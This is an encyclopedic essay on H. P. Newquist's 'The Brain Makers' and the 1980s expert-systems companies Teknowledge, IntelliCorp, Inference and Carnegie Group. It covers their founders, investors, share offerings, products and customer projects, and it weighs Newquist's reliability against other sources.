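# H. P. Newquist on the expert-systems startups: Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and their peers

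## The book, its author and the software it describes

*The Brain Makers*, published in 1994, is a history of artificial intelligence by the American journalist Harvey P. Newquist. Its main subject is the business that grew up around AI in the 1980s, when researchers left university laboratories to found companies with investors' money. Many of these companies dealt in expert systems, programs that answer questions in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human specialists. Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group sold tools for building such programs, and the press called the four vendors the "Gang of Four". They grew with the boom and shrank in the "AI winter" that followed, when AI's funding, sales and reputation fell.

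Newquist reported on these firms while they were in business. His website, where he goes by HP Newquist, lists columns for the trade paper *Computerworld*, for *AI Expert* and for *The Expert Systems Journal*. He also founded and published a newsletter, *AI Trends*. According to an older page of the site, HP Newquist's *Artificial Intelligence*, he turned to the book after ten years of this work and at least a million words. He has now published more than thirty books, on subjects from blood to chocolate, and also directs a guitar museum.

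Sams Publishing in Indianapolis published the first edition, Newquist's *The Brain Makers* (1994), which has 488 pages. Newquist's *The Brain Makers* (2018) is an e-book from the Relayer Group, a company he directs. The store listing gives it 861 pages, but screen pages and printed pages do not compare well, so the text may have grown by much less than that suggests. The new material continues the story past 2015, when, according to the publisher's description, AI "came roaring back". The 1994 text is the more important one for the expert-systems companies, because Newquist wrote it within a few years of the events and it is the version that reviewers read and later writers cite.

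He still speaks about AI in public, mostly as curator of a touring museum exhibition that the Relayer Group created in 2019. At a preview of its Seattle run in 2022, he defined AI as "the attempt by humans to create machines that think like humans", as GeekWire's *New exhibit at Seattle museum explores origins and potential of artificial intelligence* reported. During the Memphis run he told Clark, in *Artificial intelligence at MoSH*, that AI was not yet something to fear, but that people needed to understand it. In an early 2025 interview for East Idaho News' *New Museum of Idaho exhibit highlights history and evolution of AI*, he said companies would not regulate themselves because too much money was at stake. He said he disliked government regulation but wanted "some guardrails", and he compared AI to nuclear power, which people can use for good or evil.

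### Rules, engines and shells

In an ordinary business program of the period, the same code held both knowledge about the subject and instructions for using it. A bank that wanted to change its lending policy needed a programmer to rewrite the code. An expert system separates the two. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the subject, most of them in the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". The inference engine is general machinery that applies the rules to a particular case. Someone also has to interview the specialist, who has often never written the rules down, and draft them. This work is called knowledge engineering.

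Edward Shortliffe wrote MYCIN, the program that set the pattern for expert systems, at Stanford University in the early 1970s for his doctorate. He wrote it in Lisp, a programming language that American AI laboratories preferred and corporate computing departments hardly used. MYCIN used a physician's answers about a patient to identify the bacteria likely to be causing a severe infection, such as meningitis, and recommended antibiotics, with the dose adjusted to body weight. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program for chemists, was built around a search through the possible arrangements of a molecule's atoms. MYCIN needed so little search that Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, thought one could view it purely as a body of knowledge. He judged that it had all the features that later became the clichés of expert systems.

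The Stanford group removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and called the remaining system EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". According to *The Emycin Manual*, by van Melle, Scott and colleagues, EMYCIN kept the format for rules and an engine that applied them by backward chaining, which means reasoning from a goal to the facts it needs. It also kept a way of marking how certain a rule or an answer was, a tolerance for missing data, and a facility that displayed the line of reasoning. The builder of a new system supplied the objects that the program would reason about, their attributes, and the rules that connected those attributes. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) already described consultation programs in several areas of medicine and one branch of engineering, so the engine did carry over to new subjects, though most of them were still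 medical.

EMYCIN was the model for the commercial shell, an expert system that a vendor sells with an empty knowledge base for the customer to fill in. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group produced EMYCIN, co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

An invented example shows how a shell works once it has some rules in it. Suppose that a bank has bought one and entered three rules for approving small loans:

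- Rule 1: if the applicant's income is steady and the applicant's debts are light, then approve the loan.
- Rule 2: if the applicant has held the same job for at least two years, then the income is steady.
- Rule 3: if monthly debt payments are under 30 percent of monthly income, then the debts are light.

The applicant, who is also invented, has held her job for four years, earns $3,000 a month and pays $600 a month on a car loan. The system has none of this information when the consultation starts.

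1. The goal is to establish "approve the loan". The engine searches for a rule that ends in this conclusion and finds Rule 1, which requires a steady income and light debts.
2. Nothing on file settles whether the income is steady, so this becomes a goal in its own right. Rule 2 ends in it and requires the number of years in the job. No rule can supply that number, so the program prompts the bank clerk, who types in four. Four is at least two, and the engine records the income as steady.
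3. The engine goes back to Rule 1 and takes up the second condition. Rule 3 ends in it and requires two figures, which the clerk enters. $600 is 20 percent of $3,000, under the limit, so the debts are light.
4. Both conditions of Rule 1 now hold, and the program displays its advice to approve.

If the applicant had started her job six months ago, Rule 2 would have failed, so Rule 1 would have failed too, and the clerk would not have had to ask about the car loan. Working backward from the goal avoids unnecessary questions. It also makes explanation easy. If the clerk wonders why the number of years matters, the program can display Rule 2 and the goal that led to it.

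Specialists are usually less sure of their rules than this bank, so EMYCIN allowed a rule to carry a number for its strength. When a rule joined several conditions with "and", the engine multiplied the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's strength. If Rule 2 has a strength of 0.8, Rules 1 and 3 each have a strength of 0.9, and the clerk's entries are certain, then the steady income has a certainty of 0.8 and the light debts 0.9. The certainty of approval is the lower of these, 0.8, multiplied by the approval rule's strength of 0.9, which gives 0.72.

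The shell supplied the search, the prompts, the arithmetic and the explanation, and the bank's staff had to supply everything else. They had to decide that income and debt were the attributes that mattered, that two years and 30 percent were the right limits, and that 0.8 was a fair strength for Rule 2. They had to notice that Rule 2 turns away a dentist who has just moved to a better practice, write another rule for such people, and test whether it let in applicants whom a good loan officer would refuse. They also had to decide when to refuse a loan, because none of the three rules has refusal as its conclusion.

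The Stanford researchers divided this work into three phases. First the builders decide what kind of advice the program will give and what the main steps of its reasoning are. Then they spend a long period defining objects and attributes and writing a large part of the rules. In the last phase they extend and correct a knowledge base that already works. The researchers had done most of their research on the last phase and planned to work back towards the first, which was where a company using its first shell had to start.

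Phillips (1999) argues in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI startups, that the vendors underestimated all this. They assumed that a customer's computing department could install the software after a little training, but most departments "had no chance" without extensive consulting. The bank in the example would also have wanted the software to take salaries and payments from its own databases, without a clerk retyping them. If the shell was written in Lisp, someone first had to write a bridge to those databases, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive.

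### How readers received the book, and how far to trust it

Two early readers enjoyed the book. Nagle (1994) called it "a fun read" in *"The Brain Makers", by HP Newquist*, an April post on the Usenet discussion network, and described it as an exposé that mentions all the major players and trashes most of them. Jorn Barger replied that it was "totally readable and engaging" but that, given its emphasis, "The Great LISP-Machine Bubble" might have been a better title. Lisp machines were expensive workstations built to run Lisp fast, and Symbolics was the leading maker.

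Barger also condensed the book into a timeline, which somewhat supports his account. Symbolics appears in nine entries, Teknowledge in five and IntelliCorp in two, once under its earlier name, IntelliGenetics. Inference and Carnegie Group do not appear. One reader's summary is a crude measure of coverage, but it is a reason to expect Newquist to say much more about Teknowledge than about Inference or Carnegie Group.

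The press notices that HP Newquist quotes on his web page for *The Brain Makers* are favorable, as expected, since he chose them. *Omni* magazine praised the book for having the drama and revelations of a celebrity memoir. That fits the claim in the jacket text that "man is the real story".

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was much cooler about the book. In *The Great 1980s AI Bubble*, a review for *AI Magazine*, Moravec (1994) conceded that it was "pretty interesting" within a one-sided scope. He wrote that it took him a quarter of the book to recognise "a journalist with an attitude". In his reading, Newquist sneers at academics at every opportunity and fawns over executives from the best business schools. He also criticised the technical explanations, which he said range "from poor to inane".

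Moravec's more useful complaint is about what the book leaves out. Newquist sees Stanford through the companies that Feigenbaum founded, so John McCarthy's AI laboratory there barely appears, although it set off a boom in industrial robots some five years before the AI boom. Newell's research on reasoning programs at Carnegie Mellon gets little attention because nobody marketed it. Products for technical users, such as the mathematics program Mathematica, are missing. The book is therefore badly skewed as a history of the science. These omissions matter less for a history of four software vendors, since executives and finances are a large part of that subject, but without laboratories and factory floors it is hard to judge whether the products worked.

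Moravec had a stake in the argument, since he had worked in McCarthy's laboratory and Newell had spent his career at Moravec's own university. He also misdates *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of simple neural networks, to 1965. But Phillips, a friendlier reader, partly supports his criticism of the technical passages. She calls the book thorough and credits it with a close look at the personalities in both the companies and the laboratories. She adds that it does not analyse the reasons for events very deeply, and she promises a more technical approach of her own.

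She nevertheless relies on Newquist's book, which she singles out for its data, and her opening account of how AI moved from the universities into business is based largely on it. She also thanks him for his help with the industry press's perspective. Her thesis is therefore not independent evidence where her footnotes lead back to Newquist, but it is where she draws on news archives or on her more than twenty interviews with people who had worked in or around the firms.

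The book is therefore a good source on who ran a company, who funded it and how the managers fell out, but a poor one on what the software could do. Its explanations of the collapse need support from other sources. Its figures also need care, though that may be more the industry's fault than Newquist's. Barger's timeline shows AI revenues peaking at $1 billion in 1988. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig puts the industry at "billions of dollars" in the same year, including robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. Phillips, who averaged the estimates of several publications, warned that very reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year.

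Muehlhauser (2016) draws on the book in a study of what past predictions about AI should teach forecasters. He quotes a passage from page 69 in which Newquist writes that the first AI researchers came to be haunted by a question: without knowing how humans think, "how can we get a machine to think like a human?" Newquist adds that most of them expected to solve this seemingly minor problem within a matter of years. The study's source list includes a copy, dated 30 May 2016, of the Google Books catalogue page for the 1994 edition. The copy is on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

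Muehlhauser also counts Newquist among the historians who thought that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, had been right on many points. Muehlhauser agreed after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report. He concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercially useful expert systems, and hardly at all about machines with human-level intelligence. That fits the business Newquist describes, but Muehlhauser relies on other sources for it: Russell and Norvig's textbook, a history by Daniel Crevier, two articles in *Fortune* and a 1984 panel at which AI researchers warned one another of a coming winter. He uses Newquist only for points about the 1950s and 1960s, so his study doesn't test the chapters on the startups.

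## 1979 to 1986: founders, investors and share offerings

Phillips cites Newquist for the founding of Inference, IntelliGenetics and Teknowledge. Several founders and early employees gave their own accounts at a meeting of expert-systems pioneers in May 2018, and the transcript is the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). They were recalling events from more than thirty years earlier and are unreliable on dates, but they explain why the companies started much better than Phillips's thesis does.

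### How the four vendors began

Alex Jacobson and Chuck Williams founded Inference in 1979 in El Segundo, near Los Angeles (Phillips, citing Newquist, p. 225). Williams had a bachelor's degree from the University of Southern California and had worked on AI at its Information Sciences Institute. The company had no strong ties to what Phillips calls the "AI Mafia" of MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. As a result, the rest of the industry often discounted it, and it struggled to win contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

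It also struggled to hire. Brad Allen, whom Williams recruited through a headhunter, told the Computer History Museum meeting that Williams had been building the software more or less alone. The company originally planned to make programs that understood ordinary language, and it raised some money by selling a mathematics program by Stephen Wolfram, then at Caltech. It did not raise venture capital until 1983, when Venrock invested.

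IntelliGenetics, which later became IntelliCorp, grew out of MOLGEN, a program for planning experiments in molecular biology that Edward Feigenbaum and Peter Friedland were working on at Stanford. In return for the biologists' time, the programmers wrote some simple tools for analysing DNA sequences. So many outside scientists used these tools that the head of the computer facility asked the group to move them elsewhere. Friedland recalled that they were happy to give academics the software free, but thought that colleagues who left for biotechnology companies should pay. He and Feigenbaum also asked other Stanford researchers whether it was time to start a general AI company, but few were interested.

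They therefore founded a gene-analysis company with two biologists, Laurence Kedes and Douglas Brutlag. Friedland dated the founding to 1979. Phillips, citing pages 186–187 of Newquist, gives September 1980, as does the company's profile in *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), by the market research firm INPUT. The later date is therefore probably right. The company changed its name to IntelliCorp in June 1984, as it moved into general expert-systems software.

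Feigenbaum and Friedland were also among the twenty founders of Teknowledge in 1981. According to Phillips, who cites pages 219–221 of Newquist, the founders expected to make more money from expert systems than from genetics, and spent their first year mostly on consulting. Denny Brown, who joined from Stanford in January 1982, remembered the early company mainly as a school. In another session of the Computer History Museum meeting, he said its courses ranged from a one-day executive briefing to a six-month programme with up to 24 trainees. Early in 1982 the board hired Lee Hecht as chief executive. Hecht was a former university lecturer who had founded several cash-management companies and a film company.

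Mark Fox, Jaime Carbonell, Raj Reddy and John McDermott, all of Carnegie Mellon, began discussing a company on Sunday mornings in 1982, and Reddy incorporated Carnegie Group without telling the others. Phillips dates the company to 1983. McDermott had already built XCON, an expert system that checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. Digital heard about Carnegie Group and offered contracts worth "a million or two", as Fox remembered it, plus a million dollars' worth of equipment in exchange for shares. Digital would not sign without a business plan, so the four professors wrote one to fit the offer.

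### Japan and the Pentagon

According to Phillips, DARPA reduced its support for AI in the late 1970s because the research had produced little of clear military use, and American researchers looked to industry to continue their work. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own and license work they had done with federal money. Friedland considered the act extremely important for IntelliGenetics, but Fox disagreed about its value because, in his experience, university code was never good enough to sell.

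Japan's Fifth Generation project was a programme of government, industry and universities that aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Phillips dates its start to 1981, and INPUT dates its announcement to 1982. Inference and IntelliGenetics already existed by then, but the project helps explain why large companies and the American government were soon so willing to pay for their work.

Feigenbaum did a lot to spread the alarm. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which, Phillips writes, "aimed to scare his readers into action" and succeeded in directing funds into AI research. Both of his companies stood to gain. In November 1983 one of them, IntelliGenetics, also found an investor in Japan. CSK, a Japanese software company, agreed to buy shares in it after receiving the exclusive right to distribute its expert-systems software in Japan.

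The fear of Japanese competition was real, though. INPUT listed the Japanese project first among the reasons it expected the AI market to grow, and reminded readers what had happened to American makers of televisions and cars. Doug Lenat, another founder of Teknowledge, said America had been "scared to death". He left Stanford for MCC, a research consortium in Texas in which about twenty large companies each invested $2 million to $3 million a year. Congress had to relax antitrust law to permit the consortium.

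The Pentagon responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Phillips writes that it gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI, a figure that seems to come from her interview with Williams of Inference. She argues that government sponsorship created an artificial market for expert-systems tools, and that this market produced the early success of all four vendors. INPUT's report supports her point about the importance of military demand. INPUT expected most spending on expert-systems applications in 1985 to go to custom software, particularly for the Department of Defense.

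The industry directory *Who's Who in Artificial Intelligence* (Kemoff, 1986) attributed both MCC and the Pentagon's AI budget to the Japanese effort and reported that venture money was "fluidly available". The directory sold advertising to the industry, so it was not neutral. But Friedland also remembered strong interest in the industry, with almost 10,000 people at the main international AI conference in 1985, about 8,500 of whom had come for the trade show.

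### The corporate investors

Much of the early money came from large industrial companies. Carnegie Group took no venture capital. When Fox gave talks at Ford, Boeing and Texas Instruments, he would mention over lunch that Digital had invested, and his hosts would ask whether they could invest too. The table gives the main sums that Phillips reports, with her sources where they are clear.

| Vendor | Investor | Reported investment | Source |
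|---|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | General Motors | $3 million for 11% in 1984, later raised to $4.1 million | Phillips, from the *New York Times* for the first sum |
| Teknowledge | Procter and Gamble | $4 million | Phillips, from Newquist, p. 307 |
| Teknowledge | NYNEX, a telephone company | $3 million | Phillips, from Newquist, p. 307 |
| Teknowledge | FMC, a defence contractor | $3.2 million; an 11% share | Phillips, from Newquist, p. 307; share from INPUT |
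| Carnegie Group | Digital | $2 million for 10% in 1984 | Phillips, from Newquist, pp. 304–305 |
| Carnegie Group | Ford | $6.5 million, or about $14 million | Phillips, from Newquist, p. 307, and the *Los Angeles Times* |
| Carnegie Group | Texas Instruments | $5 million | Phillips, from Newquist, p. 307 |
| Carnegie Group | Boeing | $1.6 million | Phillips, from Newquist, p. 307 |
| Inference | Lockheed | $6 million in total by March 1986 | Phillips, from Dow Jones |
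| Inference | Ford | About $14 million in 1985, including contracts | Phillips, from the *Los Angeles Times* |
| Inference | Venrock and other venture investors | Around $30 million in at least eight rounds, some of them after 1986 | Phillips, from her interview with Williams |

The rows for Ford are the least reliable, because Phillips gives two different figures for its investment in Carnegie Group and doesn't comment on the difference. In her account of Carnegie Group, she follows Newquist and gives the figure as $6.5 million. In her account of Inference, she writes that Ford put about $14 million into that company and "a similar amount" into Carnegie Group.

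The most likely explanation is that the larger sums include payment for work. Phillips describes the $14 million for Inference as a mixture of shares, development contracts and technology transfer. According to the *Los Angeles Times* headline she cites, Ford took a 10% stake. If the whole $14 million had bought shares, Inference would have been worth $140 million, which is not believable. *Business Week*, which Phillips also cites, put Inference's total funding in February 1986 at $15 million. Lockheed had supplied about $4 million of that by then, leaving no more than $11 million from Ford, Venrock and everyone else.

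The same problem affects Carnegie Group. Even with the lower figure for Ford, the investments from its four backers in the table total $15.1 million, but *Business Week* reported $11 million. Fox said Texas Instruments bought shares and also guaranteed $2 million to $3 million in projects, and that Ford and Boeing made similar deals, so one reporter might have counted only the shares and another the whole package. Some of the money may also have arrived after February 1986.

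General Motors paid $3 million for 11% of Teknowledge, which implies the whole company was worth about $27 million. FMC's purchase implies about $29 million. Digital's purchase implies that Carnegie Group was worth $20 million when it consisted of four professors and had no product.

These valuations are probably too high, because the investors wanted the companies' technology as well as their shares. INPUT reported that Teknowledge was developing a program to help General Motors' mechanics diagnose engine faults, and that it would help FMC bid for defence contracts. Ford wanted systems from Inference for approving credit and designing brakes. A car company might reasonably pay $3 million for early access to a new technology, even if it doubted that the shares would ever be worth that much.

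Some of the vendors' best customers were also their shareholders. Fox said that many of Carnegie Group's clients had no particular problem to solve and only wanted to find out what AI could do for them. Such sales are weak evidence that a company with no stake in the vendor would buy the same software. INPUT nevertheless advised vendors to recruit large users into product development, because the vendors knew little about business applications.

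### Selling shares to the public

IntelliGenetics was the first AI company to go public. According to INPUT, it had raised $583,000 from venture investors in August 1981 and $1,402,000 in March 1982. The total matches Feigenbaum's memory that the founders asked for $1 million and got $2 million. In December 1983 the company offered 1.6 million shares at $6 each, for a total of $9.6 million, or $8.5 million after costs according to INPUT. Friedland's figure of about $7 million seems to be misremembered.

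INPUT counted close to five million shares in March 1984, so at the offering price the company was worth about $30 million. In the year to June 1983 it had sold $585,000 of software and services and lost $730,000. Investors were paying about fifty times annual sales for a company that had never made a profit. Most of them thought they were buying into biotechnology, and Friedland said the 1983 prospectus was almost entirely about biology.

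IntelliCorp's second prospectus was almost entirely about expert systems. Revenue had risen from about $2 million in 1984 to about $9 million in 1985, and the company raised $22.7 million. Phillips dates this offering to late 1985 and names Montgomery Securities as the bank, while Friedland named Morgan Stanley and another firm. He thought the company had sold about a quarter of itself, which would value it at about $90 million. He also agreed with an estimate that it was worth $80 million at its height. IntelliCorp was therefore worth about three times as much as two years before, but its price relative to revenue had fallen a long way, to about ten times.

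Teknowledge followed in March 1986 at $13 a share. Phillips, using press reports, gives this as 81 times annualized earnings of 16 cents a share. For $13 to equal a more ordinary fifteen times earnings, profit per share had to rise more than fivefold. A software business can grow that much because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. Consulting needs more staff for every extra contract, and in the last six months of 1985 services brought in half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter.

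Curt Monash, who became an analyst in 1981, followed the AI vendors closely. In *AI memories*, a post on his blog Software Memories, he recalls earning his biggest investment banking bonus by helping Teknowledge raise money. He had found the company's standard demonstration, which chose a wine to go with a meal, "stunningly trivial". When he suggested a more serious one, Teknowledge said it lacked the resources. This alarmed him, and he writes that he should have paid more attention. In a companion post, he admits that he earned fees by encouraging people to make money-losing investments in Teknowledge and two other AI companies, and that he may have been too close to the industry.

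Other financiers were more careful. At a 1983 MIT conference on the AI business, which Phillips describes, the venture capitalist Frederick Adler called AI "faddish" and asked what needs it would meet. Press assessments of AI changed within months. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported in February 1985 that AI was out of favour with venture investors, but in August it named AI among the areas most likely to grow fast.

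### Forecasts for 1990

Investors who paid these prices were relying on growth, and forecasters predicted a lot of it. According to figures Phillips takes from *Business Week*, expert-systems sales were $74 million in 1985 and would reach $800 million in 1990, an increase of 61% a year. INPUT expected sales of all AI software and services to grow from $115 million to $885 million, about 50% a year.

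The two forecasts are closer than they look, because INPUT's total included programs that answered questions typed in English, worth $40 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1990. Without these, INPUT's total is $75 million for 1985, almost exactly *Business Week*'s figure, and $685 million for 1990. Only $20 million of the 1985 sum was for the vendors' main products, shells and AI programming languages. Most of the rest was for finished applications and custom work. INPUT forecast 63% annual growth for shells and languages, which it explained largely by the small starting base.

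Forecasts for AI as a whole varied much more. In 1986, forecasts for 1990 ranged from $2 billion in *Financial World* magazine to $12 billion from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. INPUT left out robots, vision systems, simple speech recognition and specialised hardware sold without software, and including them would give a much larger number. Arthur D. Little also had an interest in the market it was measuring, since it had its own AI centre and appears in INPUT's list of IntelliCorp's clients.

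Phillips puts actual revenues at around $400 million, which is a fifth of the lowest of these forecasts for all AI, a thirtieth of the highest, and less than half of INPUT's narrower forecast. Her source is a *Wall Street Journal* article from July 1990, so the figure can't be a full count for that year. Other writers give higher estimates of the industry's size, which would make the forecasts' error smaller. She has no 1990 figure for expert systems alone, but $800 million for them would have been twice her figure for the entire industry.

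INPUT reported in 1985 that very few expert-systems applications were in operation and that the first sales of shells had been sluggish. It thought sales would improve as the vendors hired more salespeople and learned which industries to approach. It also warned that once the vendors had sold to the aerospace and defence companies, their remaining prospects would know little or nothing about expert systems and would need long sales campaigns and extensive training.

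## 1983 to 1989: what the vendors promised and what customers could use

IntelliCorp, Teknowledge and Inference all had shells on sale by the end of 1984, and Carnegie Group had one by 1986. The table mostly follows Phillips, who takes the two prices from pages 265–266 of Newquist. Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic, was more popular in Europe and Japan than in the United States.

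| Product | Vendor | On sale | Price | Language | Early machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEE | IntelliCorp | Late 1983 | About $60,000 | Lisp | Symbolics and Xerox Lisp machines |
| M.1 | Teknowledge | 1984 | About $12,000 | Lisp or Prolog, later C | PCs |
| S.1 | Teknowledge | By about 1984 | More than M.1 | Lisp or Prolog, later C | Workstations |
| ART | Inference | 1984 | Not given | Lisp | Symbolics Lisp machines |
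| Knowledge Craft | Carnegie Group | By 1986 | Not given | Lisp | Digital and Hewlett-Packard workstations |

KEE, the Knowledge Engineering Environment, was strongest at describing things. A programmer could define a pump once, with slots for its pressure and temperature, and reuse the description for every pump in a factory. KEE's rule engine was simple, whereas Teknowledge put most of its effort into the rules. ART, the Automated Reasoning Tool, combined rules with descriptions like KEE's and could explore several assumptions side by side. Teknowledge's S.1 was more powerful than its M.1, but the two were incompatible, so a customer who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite the whole system.

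Buyers of KEE or ART also needed a Lisp machine. Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp told the Computer History Museum meeting that these cost $100,000 each, though his company got Texas Instruments' Explorer for $40,000. With KEE at $60,000, a first working copy cost roughly $100,000 to $160,000, not counting the work of writing rules. Fritz Kunze, whose company Franz sold a version of Lisp, told another session that the machines made the price of the vendors' software "just too high". From 1985 IntelliCorp let customers run finished KEE programs on ordinary minicomputers, but writing the programs still required a Lisp machine.

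Participants' memories and documents from the time correct Phillips on two points. She suggests that KEE came from EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without its medical knowledge. But Friedland told the Computer History Museum that IntelliCorp planned to base KEE on a different program, UNITS, until engineers hired from Texas Instruments designed something new. Phillips also presents S.1 as a later addition to M.1, but Hayes-Roth lists both as already available in *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, a survey of the American industry from about 1984. He was a founder of Teknowledge, so he is the better source on this.

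In 1983 Inference's co-founder Chuck Williams told the press that selling development tools would not work, but a year later the company launched a tool of its own, ART. Brad Allen, who helped write it, recalled that the team started in the spring of 1984 and launched it at that year's national AI convention in Austin, Texas. Within a few months, he said, Inference was taking in about $1 million a month, perhaps 60% from licences and 40% from services.

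That is hard to reconcile with INPUT's 1985 finding that the first shells had sold slowly, and Allen was speaking from memory. He also thought the sales had misled the company. In a later session of the Computer History Museum meeting, he called them "an illusion" because the buyers were all early adopters and federal money had distorted the market. Once these organisations had learned what ART could do, they decided it was too expensive or chose to do the work themselves.

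### What the salesmen said in Austin

The 1984 convention attracted more than 3,000 people, two thirds of them from outside universities. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, described salesmen who sometimes sounded like carnival barkers. Inference announced in its brochure that "artificial intelligence has finally come of age" and that people could now program human knowledge and experience into a computer. The makers of TIMM, a competing tool, wrote "We've built a better brain" and pointed out that expert systems do not fall ill, resign or retire early. IBM, Xerox and Digital were more restrained. The scientists' own association was handing out bumper stickers that read "AI: It's for Real", but many of the scientists found the vendors' slogans embarrassing.

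Teknowledge had a better advertisement because it concerned a real task. The company had helped the French oil firm Elf Aquitaine build a program that advised drilling crews on retrieving broken drill bits. One of the specialists who had supplied the knowledge said in a promotional film that the program "thinks like I do on my best days every day". He was assessing a program based on his own judgement, though, and his remark does not show how much money it saved.

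Edward Feigenbaum made the promise that mattered most to customers, that tools such as ART would let companies build expert systems without hiring people with doctorates. He told Johnson that companies were paying senior knowledge engineers $70,000 to $90,000 a year, even though "senior" meant only that they had built a couple of systems. He thought the shortage of engineers was temporary and that the vendors would break the monopoly of "an arcane, esoteric priesthood".

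His own company's training courses suggest this was optimistic. In a brochure from August of its first year, Teknowledge (1981) advertised an eleven-month technical course for project leaders. Better tools might have shortened the course, but a customer would still have needed someone who could interview a specialist and turn the answers into rules.

Hayes-Roth was more careful than the brochure writers. He called the expert systems of the day "narrow, shallow and brittle" compared with a human expert. They had no common sense and did not learn from experience, and they had trouble with problems involving space or time. He advised builders to choose problems that a specialist could solve over the telephone in between three minutes and three hours, and to avoid any on which specialists disagreed. He also gave rough sizes:

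- About 50 rules were enough for an interesting demonstration, and sometimes for a practical commercial system.
- A convincing demonstration needed about 250.
- Expert competence in a narrow area needed 500 to 1,000.
- Expertise in a whole profession needed about 10,000.

His estimates of the benefits were less cautious. He wrote that a typical system might improve performance on a task by a factor of two to ten. A company that handled thousands of cases a year and gained more than £100 on each could earn over a million dollars annually from one application. He thought such numbers "quite typical", but he estimated that American organisations were deploying only 15 systems at the time, which is very few to generalise from.

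He also estimated that the engineering time needed for each rule had halved every two years for fifteen years, which would be a fall of about 99%, so he expected many useful systems to be ready within a year. But time per rule is a poor guide to total cost, because a customer also had to connect the program to its other computers and keep the rules up to date.

### The wine list and the airline

Teknowledge hired several salespeople straight from business school to sell M.1 to large companies. They had no time to prepare a proper demonstration, so they showed "The Wine Advisor", a program for choosing wine. Corporate buyers were not impressed, and M.1 was hard to sell at first. It began to sell later because it was cheap and ran on a PC.

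In this part of her account, Phillips cites both Newquist (pp. 295–298) and an interview with Randy Davis, a founder of Teknowledge, so the story may come from either. Curt Monash's memory of the same demonstration supports it. Wine was an easy subject because everyone in the room understood it and nobody could prove the advice wrong. For the same reasons, it didn't show a bank or a manufacturer whether M.1 could handle a problem that cost them money. A more serious example would have needed a specialist's time and many more rules.

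IntelliCorp's airline project was a much more serious use of a shell. In 1985 the computer maker Sperry agreed to provide consulting work and pay $4 million, almost half of IntelliCorp's revenue that year, for the right to market KEE. Walker (2023), in *Sperry Univac Pioneers Application of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that Sperry became interested after its chairman, Gerry Probst, told a meeting that the company had missed the minicomputer and then the personal computer, and wanted to know whether AI would be "the next big thing". Probst set up a task force under Walker, who had worked on airline reservation systems.

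Sperry was working with Northwest Orient Airlines on SeatAdvisor, a program that would continually work out the highest price the airline could get for each seat. The developers used KEE on Texas Instruments' Explorers. After Northwest merged with Republic Airlines, it dropped the unfinished project as a distraction (Phillips, citing Newquist, pp. 308–311).

This was bad luck for IntelliCorp. SeatAdvisor never had to price seats for the merged airline, so the episode is not evidence for or against KEE's adequacy. It does show that a large licence sale could come long before any useful result. Sperry had agreed to pay for KEE because it hoped to sell it to others, so the $4 million reflects Sperry's expectations more than its customers' needs.

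### American Express

The vendors' best-known success was the Authorizer's Assistant, which helped American Express decide whether to approve purchases on its cards. Inference won the contract in 1986 and used ART on a Symbolics Lisp machine. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build (Phillips, citing Newquist, pp. 401–402). The rule count is within Hayes-Roth's range for expert competence in a narrow area, and six months is less than the year he allowed.

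The reported return was 45% to 67% a year from productivity savings alone. Phillips takes this figure from a November 1987 *Forbes* column by Esther Dyson, not from Newquist. It is an internal rate of return, the annual interest rate that the money spent on the program would have had to earn to do equally well. For example, a program that costs $1 million and lasts five years would have to save about $530,000 a year to return 45%, and about $730,000 to return 67%. In either case, it would pay for itself in less than two years.

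The column appeared at most 22 months after American Express signed the contract, and the prototype alone took six of those months, so the return must have been partly a forecast. Even if the true figure was half as high, American Express still did well.

The choice of problem helped. A card company makes this kind of decision repeatedly, so a small improvement in each one adds up to a lot of money. It can also check many of the decisions later by seeing which customers paid. American Express could also afford a Lisp machine and a good deal of consulting from Inference.

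Such dependence on consultants was fairly common. Phillips reports, from an interview, that IntelliCorp's engineers built or helped closely with most of the successful KEE programs. The company ran "apprenticeship programs" for customers, but found the skills much harder to pass on than it had expected. These successes show that the tools worked well for the people who had designed them, but they give little support to Feigenbaum's prediction that customers would soon be able to manage on their own.

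### Why prototypes stalled

In 1984 Hayes-Roth estimated that the United States had 70 prototypes under development, 15 systems being introduced and 10 in maintenance. Young industries always have more projects begun than finished, so these figures don't show that the other prototypes had failed. But Phillips, looking back in 1999, concludes that very few expert systems of the 1980s ever went into use. She gives no count, so this is a judgement rather than a measured failure rate. The participants' accounts help explain what went wrong after a promising start.

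A team usually began with a small part of the problem and a helpful specialist, then had more difficulty when it tried to cover the rest. Peter Hart, whose company Syntelligence built systems for banks and insurers, once interviewed a senior vice president of underwriting at a large insurance company. The man assessed risks for a living but believed that a coin that had come up tails nine times in a row was "due for heads" (Computer History Museum). Hart had to work out which of the man's beliefs were worth keeping.

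Feigenbaum told the same meeting that the difficulty of drawing out unspoken knowledge was a myth, and that a good knowledge engineer could do it. He may have been right, but there were very few good knowledge engineers. Hayes-Roth counted 40 senior knowledge engineers in the country, 150 others and 300 trainees. In 1987 the president of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, asked Feigenbaum to tell his American colleagues that "it's too hard to get the knowledge."

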